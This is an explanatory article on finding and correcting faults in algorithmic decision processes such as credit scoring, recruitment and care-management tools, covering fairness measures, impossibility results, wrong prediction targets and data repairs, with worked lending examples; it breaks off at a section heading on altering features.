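# Correcting an AI decision process that produces bad outcomes: where to intervene and how to choose

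## How an automated decision is made and how it goes wrong

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or extra medical care, and whose benefits are checked. Staff choose what the model should predict and gather records of past cases to train it on. A rule or a person then turns the model's output into an action. A decision process is this whole chain, from the choice of what to predict to the action taken about a person. A correction is any change made to the chain to remove an undesired outcome.

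Most research on corrections belongs to algorithmic fairness, which studies how decision processes treat groups that differ in a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex that the law restricts using in decisions. A process can also go wrong without any difference between groups. For example, a model can overestimate everyone's chances, or work well for three years and then become less accurate. The right place for a correction depends on the fault, but different faults can affect the final figures in the same way.

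### From the question to the follow-up

A lender wants to know who is creditworthy, but no file records creditworthiness. The lender's analysts instead train a model to predict something the files do record, such as whether a past borrower missed a payment. The recorded quantity is called the target, or label. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate problem formulation, the translation of a practical need into a prediction task. Tests of the model cannot reveal a wrong target, because they compare the model's predictions with that same target. The error shows when people with equal scores differ in what the organisation cared about, as happened with a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their illness.

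A model tends to make more errors about people who hardly appear in its data. Collecting more records of them may help, or it may do nothing. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's because its data are skewed. She adds photographs of women until the sexes are equal in number, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model predicts how suitable job candidates are, based on ratings that people gave to past candidates, and it marks women down. He adds more women to his data, but nothing changes because the model's target is wrong, and the new ratings carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

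When a group is missing from the data, there is no error rate to inspect for it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the recruitment service of Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were effectively absent from the records. The cause could be registration, search habits, employers' demands or how the dataset was cleaned.

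During training, an algorithm looks for the combination of features (the facts on file about each person) that best predicts the target. A feature is misleading when the reason it predicts the target applies only to some people, or applied only when the records were made. Overall accuracy then looks acceptable even though the errors are concentrated among the people for whom the link is weak. Concern about features such as the name of an applicant's college led the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, to reach an agreement with the lending firm Upstart in 2020. As Black and colleagues recount, investigators found a legally relevant gap between Black and white applicants' selection rates. The investigators then built models from different subsets of the features until they found one with a smaller gap and somewhat worse performance. The search took so long that Upstart updated its model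 before they had finished.

The trained model gives each applicant a score, usually an estimated probability. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 70% of cases scored 70% turn out positive. Miscalibration is comparatively easy to detect by grouping past cases by score and counting the positive outcomes in each group. But scores can be calibrated without helping to distinguish between applicants. For example, a lender's scores would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every applicant the average repayment rate.

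A threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default costs 3. An applicant who will repay with probability *p* brings in *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 75%. A lender that approves everyone at 50% or above, perhaps because 50% seems a natural midpoint, will lose money on average on the applicants below 75%, even if its scores are accurate. Bad outcomes despite accurate scores are the usual sign of a badly set threshold.

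Staff often decide how to use the model's output before it affects the person concerned. At Barcelona Activa, an analyst reads the employer's vacancy, picks search terms, queries a vendor's platform called TalentClue and draws up a shortlist from the results. Nobody records the search terms or the reasons for leaving a candidate out. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched pool and 14.6% of the shortlist. A drop in a group's share between two neighbouring stages is the symptom to look for here. Galdón-Clavell does not blame the analysts for this drop, because the records lack candidates' qualifications and experience.

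The last stage is follow-up, which is frequently missing. Barcelona Activa does not systematically record what happens to candidates after the shortlist, so it cannot check its choices against later outcomes. Without this data, an organisation will also struggle to notice drift, a change over time in the people or conditions a model is applied to. Drift shows up as figures that change although nobody has changed the process. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. Shortlisting rates for both sexes roughly halved over the same years, so the gap may have narrowed more because competition increased than because treatment became fairer. Drift can also undo a correction. Amsterdam found new gaps between groups when it piloted a welfare model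 that it had already corrected.

### A lending example

A small table makes the measures in this field easier to understand. Two groups of 100 people apply for loans. A model sorts them into three score bands, and the repayment rate in each band is the same for both groups.

| Score band | Repayment rate | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
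| High | 90% | 40 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| Mid | 50% | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Low | 10% | 20 | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| All | | 100 | 58 | 100 | 42 |

The base rate, the share of a group for whom the target is true, is 58% in group A and 42% in group B. With the costs given above, only the High band exceeds the 75% threshold, so the lender approves 60 people. Of these, 54 repay and 6 default, for a profit of 54 − 18 = 36 units. Each Mid loan loses 1 unit on average, so approving all 80 Mid applicants as well would turn the profit into a loss of 44 units.

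The process is group-blind, meaning that the lender does not use a person's group when deciding, as it would in a group-aware process. It is also the best available policy for the lender given these scores, but whether it is fair depends on how fairness is measured.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants approved (selection rate) | 40% | 20% |
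| Equal opportunity | Share approved among those who would repay (true positive rate) | 36/58 = 62.1% | 18/42 = 42.9% |
| Equalised odds | True positive rate, as above, and also share approved among those who would default (false positive rate) | 4/42 = 9.5% | 2/58 = 3.4% |
| Predictive parity | Share who repay among those approved | 36/40 = 90% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Calibration within groups | Repayment rate at each score, matching the score | 90%, 50%, 10% | 90%, 50%, 10% |
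| Equal accuracy | Share of decisions that were right | 74% | 74% |
| Balance for the positive class | Average score of those who would repay | 73.4% | 63.3% |
| Balance for the negative class | Average score of those who would default | 36.7% | 26.6% |

So the sixty loans pass on calibration, predictive parity and accuracy, but fail on every other measure. Group B's selection rate is half of group A's, well under the 80% benchmark for adverse impact in the 1978 US employment guidelines. Creditworthy people in group B are also much less likely to get a loan than creditworthy people in group A.

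A false positive here is a loan to someone who defaults, so a high false positive rate means that the lender approved a large share of the applicants who would default. In criminal justice, "positive" usually means a prediction of reoffending, so a false positive harms the person being judged. Predictive parity resembles calibration but can fail even when calibration holds, because it depends on how people's scores are distributed above the threshold. If the lender also approved the Mid band, 56 of 80 approved applicants in group A would repay (70%), compared with 38 of 60 in group B (63.3%), even though the scores would be unchanged.

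Individual fairness compares people rather than groups. It requires that similar people receive similar predictions, so somebody has to define "similar". If applicants in the same band count as similar, the lender's policy meets this requirement. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that separate thresholds for each group can equalise approval rates only by treating some similar people differently.

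### Why calibrated scores and equal error rates conflict

Whether a decision process can pass every fairness test at once became a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that it had predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk rating indicated about the same chance of reoffending in either group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were correct. She also showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates between them.

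Her argument rests on counting. Let *p* be a group's base rate, TPR and FPR its true and false positive rates, and PPV the share of approved applicants who repay. Out of *N* applicants, *pN* would repay, and the lender approves TPR × *pN* of them. Each good loan brings (1 − PPV)/PPV bad ones with it; at a PPV of 90%, that is one default for every nine repaid loans. Dividing the number of bad loans by the (1 − *p*)*N* applicants who would default gives

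FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A this is 58/42 × 1/9 × 0.621 = 9.5%, and for group B it is 42/58 × 1/9 × 0.429 = 3.4%, as in the table. Now suppose the lender kept PPV at 90% in both groups and made the true positive rates equal. Only the first factor would then differ, so group A's false positive rate would have to be 1.91 times group B's. The false positive rates could be equal only if the base rates were equal or PPV were 100%. In Chouldechova's data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

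Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three requirements: calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. The proof is short enough to run on the lending table. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would repay, so 58 in group A and 42 in group B. Let *y* be the average score of those who would repay and *x* the average score of those who would default. Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, which gives two equations:

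42*x* + 58*y* = 58 (group A)

58*x* + 42*y* = 42 (group B)

When the base rates differ, the only solution to the two equations is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. This means prediction is perfect, with everyone who would default scoring zero and everyone who would repay scoring one. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and have other solutions, such as giving everyone the base rate as a score. No scoring method can meet all three requirements unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

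Relaxing the three requirements does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of the theorem, in which scores can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Replacing the model with a loan officer does not help either, because the theorem holds however the scores are produced. Dropping a requirement does help. Without calibration, an organisation can equalise true and false positive rates, though with drawbacks. The theorem does not determine which requirement to drop, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one.

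### What a gap between groups reveals about its cause

A gap in error rates between groups is, on its own, weak evidence of a fault in the decision process. In the lending table, the target is right by construction, the scores are calibrated in both groups and the threshold maximises profit, yet the true positive rates still differ by 19 points. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates in different groups if the groups differ in their circumstances.

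The gaps to expect between groups depend on what causes what. In the lending table, the groups differ in how many people fall into each band, but the link from band to repayment is the same. The best predictor is therefore calibrated in each group, but its error rates differ. If instead a disease produces the same test results in everyone who has it but is more common in one group, Pfohl and colleagues show that a model that doesn't use group membership has equal error rates and is generally miscalibrated within groups. An auditor who expects equal error rates everywhere would flag the lending model and pass the medical one, even though the medical model's scores mean different things for patients in different groups. This analysis helps diagnose the cause of a gap but doesn't make the gap acceptable. Groups often differ because of past injustice, and Pfohl and colleagues make the large assumption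 that accurate prediction serves everyone's interests in the setting they study.

Diagnosis is harder still when the decision determines which outcomes are recorded. A lender learns whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it makes the loan, so it has no repayment records for the applicants it rejected. A model can still be right about those applicants if past approvals depended only on facts in the file and the model uses those facts. But if loan officers also relied on unrecorded information that was related to repayment, the model may be wrong about the rejected applicants in ways the lender can't detect from its records.

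A gap between groups can also be due to chance. Group B's false positive rate of 3.4% comes from two people, and one fewer default would halve it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that routine audits flag many such differences in small subgroups, while fixed cut-offs miss real differences in large groups. It proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group.

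Neither the presence nor the absence of an overall gap between groups proves whether a system is fair. Women were 51.5% of the candidates registered with Barcelona Activa and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit that compared only these two figures would have passed the system. But for full-time jobs, 9.00% of women reached the shortlist, compared with 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.76. For mid-salary jobs, the ratio was 0.79.

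Technical training apparently doesn't by itself teach people to trace a harm back to its cause. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students, all with some background in machine learning, a lecture on how choices at each stage can do harm, then asked them to explain a harm in a field of their choosing and suggest remedies. Many could not connect the harm to those choices. One team attributed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black families to its having only three racial categories, with no plausible link between them. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed more data, the remedy that failed in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example.

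### Where a correction can act, and the access it needs

Researchers group corrections by the stage at which they apply. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by giving some past borrowers' records more weight. In-processing changes the training procedure or its objective, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal approval rates. Post-processing changes the trained model's scores or decisions but not the model itself, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group.

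An organisation's choice often depends mainly on what it can access. Pre-processing requires the training data and, according to *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (2023), a detailed understanding of the features. In-processing requires a training objective that the organisation can modify, which, as the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes, is not always available. Barcelona Activa has neither kind of access to TalentClue, whose matching logic is the vendor's secret. Such limits are common, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes vendors that retrain on their own schedule and services that return predictions without showing how the model was built. Post-processing is still possible in these cases because it needs only the model's outputs and some information about the people concerned. However, *ABCFair* (2024),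 a benchmark for comparing corrections, warns that post-processing may need each person's protected attribute at every prediction, which is often infeasible. Recalibrating scores for everyone together requires only past scores and outcomes.

Researchers have not concentrated on the stages that are easiest to access. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing. Some used more than one kind. The evidence is narrower than the number of publications suggests. Of the 324 that ran experiments, 77% used the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. About 45% reported only one fairness measure, which the lending table suggests is risky, and 70% of the publications tested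 their method on only one type of model. Hort and colleagues caution that results on public datasets might not transfer to real applications.

The three categories also leave out the start and end of the decision process. Choosing a better target is not pre-processing in the usual sense, and adjusting a model does not change what an analyst does with a list of names. Black and colleagues sorted about 300 papers by the stage they dealt with and found that the work concentrated on statistical modelling and neglected stages including problem formulation and the monitoring of systems in use.

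## Correcting what the model is asked to predict

Some researchers would begin any correction with the model's target, because if the target is wrong, cleaner records and a better algorithm only help the model predict the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and Sharad Goel, who study algorithms in health care and public policy, are prominent proponents of this view. Their best-known evidence is the health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were.

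### The care-management algorithm

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, and records of the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

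The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that the scores were calibrated for cost across Black and white patients but badly miscalibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among white patients with the same score. Their costs, however, were about the same. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

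This happens because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, low trust in doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Suppose that each condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient (these numbers are invented). A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $8,000, so even a perfect model of cost would give them the same score, and making the model more accurate can't close this gap.

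The study's most quoted result, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swap relied on how many conditions each patient turned out to have, which is not available when a model makes its prediction. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but changing the target had a smaller effect when Obermeyer and colleagues tested it. They trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the target, and looked at the top 3% of patients under each.

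| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. The selected patients' share of all costs fell by 4.4 percentage points, while their share of all chronic conditions rose by 4.3 points, which seems a good trade-off for a programme meant to help sick people.

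The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the same features and training process but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement was predictable, because the new target included a measure of health and the comparison also measured health.

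### Whether a later correction could do the same

Doctors had a chance to correct the scores when they chose whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If patients had been picked at random within each score band, at the hospital's actual enrolment rate for that band, 18.3% would have been Black, so the doctors' judgement changed the share only a little.

Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of the original score. That gave 26.9%, close to the 29.2% from ignoring the original score and ranking everyone by predicted health. So a downstream step can at least partly repair a wrong target. But this repair needed a second model with a better target, and an organisation that has one could use it from the start.

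A lower cut-off for Black patients would also raise their share. But within each race, the hospital would still rank people by cost. A white patient who can't get to appointments would still have a low score, and the new cut-off wouldn't help them.

### How to find a wrong target

The method carries over to other decision processes:

1. Write down what the process is supposed to achieve, and list the recorded outcomes that bear on it. They should come from different sources where possible, as diagnoses, laboratory tests and insurance claims do.
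2. Group past cases by score. Within each group of similar scores, compare the target itself across the groups of people. A gap here means the scores are miscalibrated, which is a problem with the data or the model.
3. At the same scores, compare the other outcomes. If the target matches across groups but several other outcomes differ in the same direction, suspect the target.
4. Retrain on each alternative target with the same records, features and algorithm. Compare who is selected, and how much of each outcome the selected people account for.

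The test should compare health across races among patients with the same score. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm that sells its own risk models, described the study as testing whether one race is more likely to get priority at the same level of health. That is a different test, and a sound model can fail it. For example, the lending model fails it, although its target is right and its scores are calibrated.

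Analysts also have to make the comparison group by group. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, recommend a check called outcome cross-validation, in which analysts train a model on one outcome and test how well it predicts others that experts consider relevant. Cost does reasonably well on this check when all patients are pooled. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost model would have passed conventional validity tests for this reason, even though cost is a poor stand-in for need when access to care is unequal.

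Retraining on several targets doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for choosing the least biased of several candidate targets, and reports that it worked on the cost example with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records. Guerdan and colleagues also describe the Oracle Test, which needs no data. In this test, you imagine a model that predicts the target perfectly and ask what would still worry you about using it. For the care-management algorithm, the worry would be that some very sick people cost little.

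### Why unequal error rates can mislead

An organisation that finds unequal error rates may equalise them without examining its model's target. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a review by Coots, Linn, Goel and colleagues, argues that equalising error rates can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Its main example is lung cancer screening, where researchers recommend a scan for people whose estimated risk exceeds 2%. Below that level, the downsides of a scan, including complications from unnecessary biopsies, outweigh the expected benefit.

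At this threshold, screening would miss 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28% of Asian people, 13% of white people and 10% of Black people. The gaps exist because risk is distributed differently in each group. To bring all four rates to about 15%, doctors would need thresholds of 1.1% for Hispanic people, 1.3% for Asian people, 2.1% for white people and 2.3% for Black people. Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.3% would then lose a scan likely to help them, while some low-risk Hispanic and Asian people would get a scan likely to do them more harm than good.

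This argument holds only if the risk estimates are accurate, so a biased target is the more serious fault. When scores understate one group's need, a single threshold no longer directs care to the people who would benefit from it. Coots and colleagues set error rates aside and check the target in their example, a model for diabetes screening. Their target combines a blood test with past diagnoses. A target based on diagnoses alone would understate risk in groups that see doctors less often.

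The argument is weaker when the resource is scarce. Anyone who would benefit from a scan can have one, but a kidney given to one patient is unavailable to another. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity between groups in such cases, but would rather they make that choice openly than build it into a distorted estimate of kidney function.

### How records depart from the outcome of interest

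The cost target failed because the record was a poor measure of the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome measurement error, and it can affect any model. Courts have the same problem when they use rearrest to measure reoffending, and employers have it when they use managers' reviews to measure job performance.

Guerdan and colleagues describe four more problems that arise when the decision affects the outcome or determines whether anyone records it:

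- **Intervention effects.** If a programme keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, the patient's record looks low-risk. A model trained on such records underestimates the risk of the people the programme helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this and ruled out a large effect.
- **Selective labels.** The outcome is on file only for people who received a particular decision, such as borrowers who got a loan.
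- **Selection bias.** Past decisions favoured some kinds of people, so other kinds are scarce among the recorded outcomes.
- **Confounding.** Whoever made the past decisions acted on something missing from the file, such as a worrying phone call to a child-welfare office, and that same thing also affected the outcome.

In the lending table, the lender approved only the High band, so it knows that 36 of 40 borrowers repaid in group A and 18 of 20 in group B. It doesn't know how many of the applicants it rejected, 60 in group A and 80 in group B, would have repaid. If none would have, its true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all would have, the rate is 36/96 = 37.5% in group A and 18/98 = 18.4% in group B. Each group's rate could be anywhere in between, so with these selective labels the lender can't tell which group's creditworthy applicants it rejects more often.

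Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what an auditor can still conclude. The easier case assumes that approval depended only on facts in the file and chance, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The auditor can then estimate the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by giving more weight to borrowers who were unlikely to get a loan. A lender with a strict cut-off violates the second assumption, since nobody in the Mid band could get a loan. It could approve a few Mid applicants at random, at an average loss of 1 unit each. Ten such loans would use up more than a quarter of its profit of 36 units, which may make lenders hesitate.

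Without these assumptions, the auditor can sometimes still prove that a better rule exists. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates between two groups. For some existing rules, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

### Choosing among reasonable targets

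Even with complete records, an organisation may have several defensible targets. A lender has to decide how many missed payments count as default. A housing programme in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, ranks homeless people by adding up their predicted chances of inpatient mental-health care, a jail booking and four or more emergency visits. The programme chose both these three outcomes and their equal weights.

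Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter, using a partly synthetic version of the hospital data. They trained one model for each of the three targets in the table above, put the predictions on a common scale and combined them:

score = *w*₁ × total cost + *w*₂ × avoidable cost + *w*₃ × chronic conditions,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. They then checked whether each patient's selection depended on the weights. It did for nearly 5% of patients. When they instead kept a single target and varied the model, allowing only models that predicted the target almost as well as the best one, the figure was slightly above 2% for total cost and just above 1% for chronic conditions. An organisation that carefully compares models but takes its target for granted is therefore examining the smaller source of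 variation, at least in these data.

When the programme had room for 10% of patients, more than half of the places went to the same people under every weighting. These selections are easier to defend than the others, which depend on a judgement about what the programme is for.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients. These were 5% on total cost and 95% on chronic conditions, and the resulting score still captured each outcome reasonably well. This target is easy to justify by need, but the same search might not produce such a target elsewhere. A weighting chosen only for its effect on a group's share of the patients selected would need a separate justification.

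### When the better target is missing or disputed

Changing the target helps only if a better one has been recorded. Health has no single precise measure. The count of chronic conditions, for example, depends on diagnoses, so it probably understates illness among people who rarely see a doctor, though less than cost did.

A target that seems closer to the real goal can also introduce a new bias. Some lung cancer models predict how many years of life a person would gain from screening rather than their chance of cancer. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, so Coots and colleagues warn that such a model may partly be predicting the effects of income and geography. Other targets are subjective, such as the "investigation-worthy" label that Amsterdam used for its welfare model.

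People may also disagree about the goal. Care-management programmes choose the patients at highest risk, assuming they will benefit most. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that instead predicts how much the programme would reduce each patient's emergency visits and hospital stays. The study followed 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some clinics kept ranking patients by risk, while others switched to predicted benefit.

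The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by only 20.4%. Ranking by benefit favoured patients with newer diagnoses, fewer conditions and more practical obstacles, such as an insurer refusing to pay for a medicine. Clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months than expected, from a base of 187.5.

An effect of that size deserves some suspicion, because the clinics were not randomised and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. Staff engaged about 31% of the patients, and the estimated reduction among them was 208.4 visits. If the programme helped only the people it engaged, the overall reduction would be about 64 visits, not 92. The rest may reflect other differences between the clinics.

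Ranking patients by benefit can pass over the sickest. Even a perfect trial would not settle whether a programme should go to the people who are worst off or to those it can help most, because that depends on the programme's purpose. Like cost, the benefit model's target is a measure of care used, so it needs the same checks.

### What health algorithms predict now

There is little evidence that health systems have changed their targets. When Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* covered the findings in 2019, eight of the top US health insurers declined to comment. Obermeyer and colleagues described adding better health measures to the manufacturer's product as a goal, so the 84% cut is a result on past data, not a measured change in care. In April 2026, Sheth and colleagues still described scores that predict cost or hospital use as typical in Medicaid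 programmes.

The Framingham Risk Score, a heart-disease calculator, predicted only coronary heart disease and left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. The American Heart Association's recent PREVENT equations include heart failure. According to research that Coots and colleagues cite, switching to PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer US adults eligible for statins or blood-pressure drugs, and would affect a larger proportion of Black adults than white adults. The broader target is only one reason for this. PREVENT also drops race as a feature, and the equations it replaces overestimated risk in all groups.

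Formal audits may not push organisations to reconsider their targets. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective can certify the wrong one. They want auditors to record who chose the target, what the alternatives were and why it represents the social goal. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes checking before deployment what the target measures and for whom. It also proposes then reporting who enrols, because patients offered a place may not take it up if they distrust the health system or don't speak its language.

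## Repairing the training data

A model can have a suitable target and still learn from bad records. For example, staff may have treated one group's late payments more harshly than another's, or one group's files may be incomplete. Pre-processing tries to repair such records before training. *Data-Centric Algorithmic Fairness* (Deck, Zipperling and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach because it can deal with bias at its source. The paper adds that corrections made during or after training are legally contested, and that practitioners often resist them for fear of losing accuracy.

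Most pre-processing repairs work with any training algorithm, so an organisation can keep the kind of model it already uses. Pre-processing also lets the owner of the data act when other people will do the training. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) describes a data manager who repairs a dataset before distributing it. The recipients can then train fairer models without using any fairness technique themselves, or even knowing about the repair.

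The simplest repair is to delete the protected attribute, but this often achieves little. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees on several datasets with and without it. On US census data, the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model predicted to have high incomes was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it. On Dutch census data, deleting the column cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points, which is still large. The remaining features can reveal a person's sex indirectly, so a model trained without the column can still treat men and women differently.

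### Collecting missing cases

Collecting more data is the only repair that adds information. It reduces a group's error rate only if the errors come from too few records, and not from a model that is too simple or features that don't determine the outcome. In the lending table, half of the Mid applicants in each group repay, and a million more records with the same features wouldn't help predict which applicants those are.

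Before paying for new data, an organisation can check whether more records would reduce a group's error rate. It can train the model on a quarter, a half and then all of the group's existing records, and see whether the error rate is still falling. Deck and colleagues recommend withholding data in this way. If more records would help, Slice Tuner, one of the tools they review, can divide the collection budget among parts of the dataset to improve both accuracy and fairness. An organisation can instead build a new dataset, such as FairFace, which contains face images balanced by race, gender and age.

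Lending to a few Mid applicants at random would also supply missing cases, but it would cost money. Researchers have mostly neglected extending the data. Of the 41 studies of data-level methods that Deck and colleagues reviewed, 35 modified existing data, only six dealt with extending it, and none combined the two. Deck and colleagues suspect that the expense and unpredictable benefits deter people.

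### Relabelling, reweighing and resampling

The other repairs use existing records. Suppose the lender knows the outcomes of all 200 applicants in the lending table. The repayment rate is 58% in group A and 42% in group B, a gap of 16 percentage points. Kamiran and Calders describe several ways to remove such a gap from the data without changing the overall number of repaid loans.

Their relabelling method, which they call massaging, changes some of the recorded outcomes:

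1. Train a provisional model and use it to rank the applicants.
2. Calculate how many pairs of labels to change: gap × (size of A × size of B) / total = 0.16 × (100 × 100) / 200 = 8.
3. In group B, take the eight defaulters with the highest scores and mark them as having repaid. These are the two in the High band and six from the Mid band.
4. In group A, take the eight repayers with the lowest scores and mark them as having defaulted. These are the two in the Low band and six from the Mid band.
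5. Train the final model on the altered records.

Each group now has 50 repaid loans. The method picks these applicants because their features fit their recorded outcomes least well, so changing those outcomes should reduce accuracy only slightly. If the label records a human judgement, such as a hiring decision, these are also the cases in which prejudice is most likely to have decided the outcome. But whether a loan was repaid is a fact, and a lender may be reluctant to train a model on records it has deliberately falsified.

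Reweighing leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts during training. The weight of a record is

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome).

The numerator is the share of people who would have that combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. For people in group A who repaid, the weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.29 = 0.862.

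| Group and outcome | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 58 | 0.862 | 50 |
| A, defaulted | 42 | 1.190 | 50 |
| B, repaid | 42 | 1.190 | 50 |
| B, defaulted | 58 | 0.862 | 50 |

Each group now has a weighted repayment rate of 50%. During training, a mistake about someone in group B who repaid counts more than a mistake about someone in group B who defaulted, and the reverse is true in group A.

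For algorithms that can't use weights, resampling gets the same totals by copying some records and dropping others, so that group B's 58 defaulters and 42 repayers become 50 of each. Uniform sampling picks the records to copy or drop at random. Preferential sampling starts with those closest to the boundary between the two outcomes, as relabelling does.

Kamiran and Calders tested the methods on unaltered census data. With preferential sampling, the gap between men and women fell from 17.9 points to 0.1 for a model that classifies each person by the most similar people on file. For a decision tree, the gap fell from 16.5 points to 3.3, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.

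All these methods assume that accurate records would show the same repayment rate in both groups. This is false in the lending table, where the recorded outcomes are correct by construction and the repayment rates differ. If a model trained on the reweighed records could use the applicant's group, it would put a Mid applicant's chance of repaying at 42% in group A and 58% in group B, although the true figure is 50% in both. Kamiran and Calders accept that equal rates are often too strong a requirement. For example, they consider it acceptable for a car insurer to reject more men than women because more men have had several accidents.

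### Altering the features

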